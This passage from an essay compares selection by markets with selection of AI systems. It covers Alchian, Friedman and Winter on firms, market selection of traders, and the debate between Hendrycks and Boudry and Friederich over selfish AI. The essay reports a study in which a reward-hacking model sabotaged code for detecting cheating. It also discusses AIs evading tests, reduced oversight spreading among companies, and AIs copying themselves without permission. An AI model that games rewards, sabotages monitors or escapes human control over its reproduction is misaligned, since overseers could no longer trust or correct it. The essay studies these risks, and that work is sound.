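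*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer to testing how training affects goals. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

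They then repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions were rewarded for cheating, yet they behaved very differently elsewhere. This directly supports the modest conclusion, since the rewards did not determine what else the model would do. It also counts against the claim that developers cannot influence or predict the outcome, because adding one instruction changed it in the direction the researchers had hoped for. Nobody can rerun human evolution under different conditions, so experiments like this can answer questions about training that the human example cannot.

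## Market competition as selection

Companies that train AI systems compete to sell them, and some researchers argue that this competition is a form of natural selection that will shape how the systems behave. Economists proposed a similar idea about firms in the 1950s. If competition removes firms that waste money, the survivors should be efficient even if no manager knows how to make a firm efficient.

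### Firms that act as if they maximized profit

Textbook economics assumes that firms choose the prices and output that maximize profit. Critics objected that managers lack the information to do this. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists can make predictions even if managers choose at random. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will soon be. Similarly, suppose wages rise and no firm changes the size of its workforce. Firms that already use less labour now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour.

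Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. To survive, a firm needs to make a profit but doesn't need to maximize it, so it only has to do better than its actual rivals, which may all be badly run. It may also survive by luck. Suppose a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as both players have won equally often. Roughly a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years, so the survival of a few very old firms doesn't prove that they were well managed.

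Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew the stronger conclusion that firms behave as if they maximized expected returns, because those that do otherwise tend to lose resources. He compared them to expert billiard players, who make shots as if they had calculated the angles, since otherwise they would not be experts. His conclusion is close to MAX-C for firms. *Special Issue Introduction*, from an issue on evolutionary theories of organization, points out that Alchian claimed only that survivors would be relatively good. Some accounts blur this difference, such as a biography on Econlib that credits Alchian with the view that surviving firms came close to maximizing profits.

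Friedman thought economists should judge the assumption by its predictions, and he did not expect it to work everywhere. A model that treats cigarette companies as perfect competitors, too small to influence the price, should correctly predict the effect of a tax. The same model fails for the Second World War, when costs rose but the government capped prices. Perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the companies made more, presumably to protect their brands and market shares. Economists have to test the assumption case by case, as biologists do with optimality models.

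### Winter's objections

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), the economist Sidney Winter asked what would have to be true for competition to produce firms that maximize profit. One requirement is inheritance. Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else, but selection cannot preserve behaviour that is decided by chance each time. If a bakery sets its prices by rolling a die every month, a profitable month makes the bakery richer without making its next price any better.

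For market competition to select profitable firms, those firms also have to expand. Suppose one bakery earns 20 per cent a year on its capital and reinvests a quarter of that, while another earns 10 per cent and reinvests it all. The first grows by 5 per cent a year and the second by 10 per cent. If they start at the same size, the less profitable bakery is twice as large as the other after 15 years.

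Finally, conditions have to last long enough for the better firms to take over. Even then, competition tests only how firms respond to conditions that occur. Two firms that behave identically at today's prices earn the same profit, even if one would respond badly to a new tax. This is a problem for Friedman's argument, because economists often assume that firms maximize profit when predicting how they will respond to new taxes.

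Winter and Richard Nelson developed an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow routines, which are settled ways of producing, pricing and investing that play the part of genes. One of their simulations of economic growth repeats these steps:

1. Each firm produces what its capital and current technique allow.
2. The firms' total demand for labour sets the wage, which affects their profits.
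3. Profitable firms invest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink.
4. Firms whose profits fall below a target look for a better technique, either close to their own or by copying another firm.

The simulation roughly reproduced the growth of output, capital and wages in the United States between 1909 and 1949, although none of its firms maximized anything. Assumptions other than maximization can therefore fit such data. The fourth step, copying, has no close counterpart in the moth wood, where a pale moth cannot copy a dark one. Copying can spread a good technique without any firm closing, but it also reduces the reward for inventing one. Organizations and Markets' *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) raises the possibility that, for this reason, efficient pioneers do not survive.

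### Two investors and a coin

Betting meets Winter's conditions better than baking does, because an investor can immediately bet the winnings again. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and investors can buy contracts that pay $1 for heads or $1 for tails. Two investors start with equal wealth and bet all of it on every toss. One puts 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails, and the other puts half on each.

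Whatever the contracts cost, heads multiplies the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is:

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per toss

The ratio therefore doubles about every 34 tosses. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the first investor has 88 per cent of their combined wealth. But the second investor has about an 18 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 tosses. Shares of wealth follow the replicator equation, as the shares of asexual types do.

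Selection in this market favours the highest average growth in log wealth, not the highest expected profit. If both contracts cost 50 cents, betting everything on heads raises expected wealth by 20 per cent per toss, compared with 4 per cent for the 60/40 split. But an investor who bets everything on heads loses it all the first time the coin lands tails. The 60/40 split wins in the long run because its average log growth is the highest.

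### When accurate beliefs win

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and then Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved much more general results, in which traders need not divide their money in proportion to their beliefs. The main assumption is that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible future event. Blume and Easley show that a trader's long-run survival then depends only on beliefs and on the discount factor, which measures how much the trader values future consumption compared with present. If all traders are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs survive. Traders with wrong beliefs buy too few claims on the events that tend to occur and eventually lose almost all their wealth.

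Traders can also survive by learning. Suppose a third investor starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule after each toss, and bets accordingly. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, this investor has about 20 million times as much as the one who always splits equally, but only a twenty-sixth as much as the one who knew the odds from the start. Blume and Easley prove that the market favours Bayesian learners who have fewer unknowns to estimate, provided the truth is among the possibilities they consider.

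Differences in saving can reverse the result. Suppose the 60/40 investor spends 5 per cent of his wealth between tosses, while the 50/50 investor spends 2 per cent of hers. Her higher saving gains her 0.031 in log wealth per toss relative to him, which is more than the 0.020 he gains from better beliefs. The ratio of her wealth to his therefore doubles about every 63 tosses, even though her beliefs are wrong.

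The result can also fail if markets are incomplete. If nobody can bet on an event, wrong beliefs about it do not lead to losing bets, and they may even help. A worker who wrongly expects to lose her job may save more than a colleague with accurate beliefs and end up richer. Coury and Sciubba (2006) show that some traders with wrong beliefs can survive in incomplete markets, regardless of the traders' discount factors.

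Even in complete markets, selecting the most accurate trader can make prices less accurate. In the coin market, the price of a heads contract is the average share of wealth that investors bet on heads, weighted by how rich they are. If one investor bets 50 per cent on heads and an equally rich one bets 70 per cent, the price is 60 cents, which matches the coin's true probability of heads. But the first investor's error is slightly less costly, so she gradually gets richer relative to the second, and the price drifts towards 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about standard models of market selection and looks for conditions under which traders' opposite errors keep cancelling out.

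Leonid Kogan and colleagues showed in 2006 that irrational traders can also affect prices without surviving, that is, even when their wealth has become negligible. An optimist might give up claims on ordinary outcomes in exchange for most of the wealth if there is an extraordinary boom. The boom will probably never happen, and without it the optimist ends up with almost nothing. But today's share prices depend partly on what shares would be worth in a boom, so the optimist's bets still affect them.

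### Which firms survive

Economists have studied whether efficient firms survive more often, but they usually measure efficiency by revenue, which depends on prices as well as output. Suppose two concrete plants use the same labour and materials. One produces 110 truckloads and sells them for $91 each, while the other produces 100 and sells them for $100 each. Their revenues are almost equal, although the first plant is 10 per cent more productive.

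*Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separated efficiency from profitability, using American industries with data on both prices and quantities. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so earlier studies had underestimated how much efficiency helps a plant survive. They had also underestimated the effect of demand for the plant's products, which mattered more than efficiency. Competition therefore selects for profitability, which depends only partly on efficiency, and a plant may survive because it has a good location or loyal customers.

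Selection for efficiency can change in strength and even direction. Organizations and Markets discusses a study by Kiyohiko Nishimura and colleagues that followed Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998. It found that during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997, relatively efficient firms closed while less efficient ones survived, especially among recent entrants. In the United States, Lucia Foster, Cheryl Grim and John Haltiwanger found in 2016 that the movement of jobs between manufacturers raised productivity less in the Great Recession than in earlier recessions. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that the link between a business's productivity and its employment growth had weakened over recent decades. These findings count against treating survival as proof of efficiency, but they do not show that competition has no effect.

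### Profit and welfare

Selection for profit can make people worse off even when it works perfectly. Suppose a factory can make an item for $50 if it treats its waste, or for $40 if it dumps the waste in a river and does $15 of damage to people downstream. Factories that dump can undercut the others and replace them. Buyers save at most $10 per item, while people downstream lose $15. The dumpers spread for the same reason as the selfish individuals in the discussion of Fisher's theorem. A dumping tax of $15 per item would raise the dumpers' cost to $55, and selection would then favor factories that treat their waste.

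Markets that select for accurate beliefs can also do harm. Two people who disagree about a coin's odds may both be glad to bet, because each expects to profit, but they cannot both be right. Complete markets let the mistaken one keep betting until they have almost no money left. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which restrictions such as borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable for this kind of reason.

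### Whether competition selects for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour AIs that harm human interests. He uses Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in reproductive success, and heredity. He argues that AIs meet them because they vary, some are more successful than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more decisions to AIs to beat their rivals, and to choose the most effective AIs, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and seek power.

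*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a later version of the argument and defines selfish traits as ones that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor is selfish in this sense, whatever its motives.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs bred for gentleness do too, so the conditions alone do not predict selfishness. They argue that selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 came from people deciding what to build and release, not from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. They call this domestication and expect developers to reject AIs that show signs of selfishness. They add that domestication does not ensure safety, since people also breed dogs to fight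 and may design AIs as weapons.

Boudry and Friederich's main evidence about markets is that flying and nuclear power became safer even though companies competed to provide them. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and regulators set minimum standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its inner workings are hard to understand, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness.

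Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, published in 2026, draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. But they find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objections and answers them:

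| Objection | Boudry's answer |
|---|---|
| Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose parameters are public, so many people are selecting at once | Thousands of people with different aims also bred dogs and crops |
| A company may select for docility, but online platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack | The harm comes from what those people want, not from blind selection |
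| Breeders choose animals for traits like fur and milk, while developers select AIs for intelligence, which humans need to stay in control | Chess programs became far better than humans without becoming harder to control |

The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Boudry's other answers show that such selection is not blind, but selection by people can still produce traits that nobody wanted. The breeders' aggressive hens and the polluted river are examples. A harmful trait can spread if it accompanies something people reward and those people do not notice it or are not harmed by it.

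Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain where an AI's selfishness comes from, because an AI would hide selfish motives from its developers only if it already had them. But Charles Ofria's self-copying programs, which had no motives, evolved to evade his speed test. Those programs controlled their own reproduction, which today's commercial AIs mostly do not. Even so, a developer's tests could also favour AIs that pass without having the intended trait.

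Winter's question about inheritance is harder for Hendrycks to answer. Copies of a released model are normally identical, so there is no variation among them to select. Differences arise mainly when developers deliberately train new models or modify old ones. Developers may reuse code, data and methods from an earlier model, and may also borrow ideas from competitors. The new model will inherit a tendency to deceive only if what they reuse produces that tendency again. Boudry and Friederich note that Hendrycks does not make clear where the variation will come from or whether the changes will be small or large.

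The criterion for market selection is also unstable, because sales depend on customers, laws and rival products, all of which can change within a year. There is no reason to expect the conditions for an optimization principle to hold. Selection could build up selfishness over many generations of AIs only if selfish traits remained profitable throughout these changes.

One part of Hendrycks's argument avoids most of these problems because it is about companies. Checking an AI's decisions takes time and money. If a company does less checking and no accident follows, it can charge less or release products sooner, and its rivals may copy it. Reduced oversight is then a routine in Nelson and Winter's sense, and it can spread even if no AI has any drive to survive, just as dumping can spread among factories. How far it spreads depends on whether customers and regulators penalize it, as they did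 with unsafe airlines. This is easier when the harm is visible and can be traced to a company.

Both sides agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

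Müller and colleagues think some methods are approaching an ecosystem scenario, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite themselves. Boudry replies that tests designed by people still largely determine which agents have offspring. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to delay cost-effective protection. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want humans to keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems.

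Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They propose assessing both a model and the whole system around it. Such an assessment might cover whether a system can start new copies without permission, whether changes persist in those copies, and whether a person decides which copies keep running.
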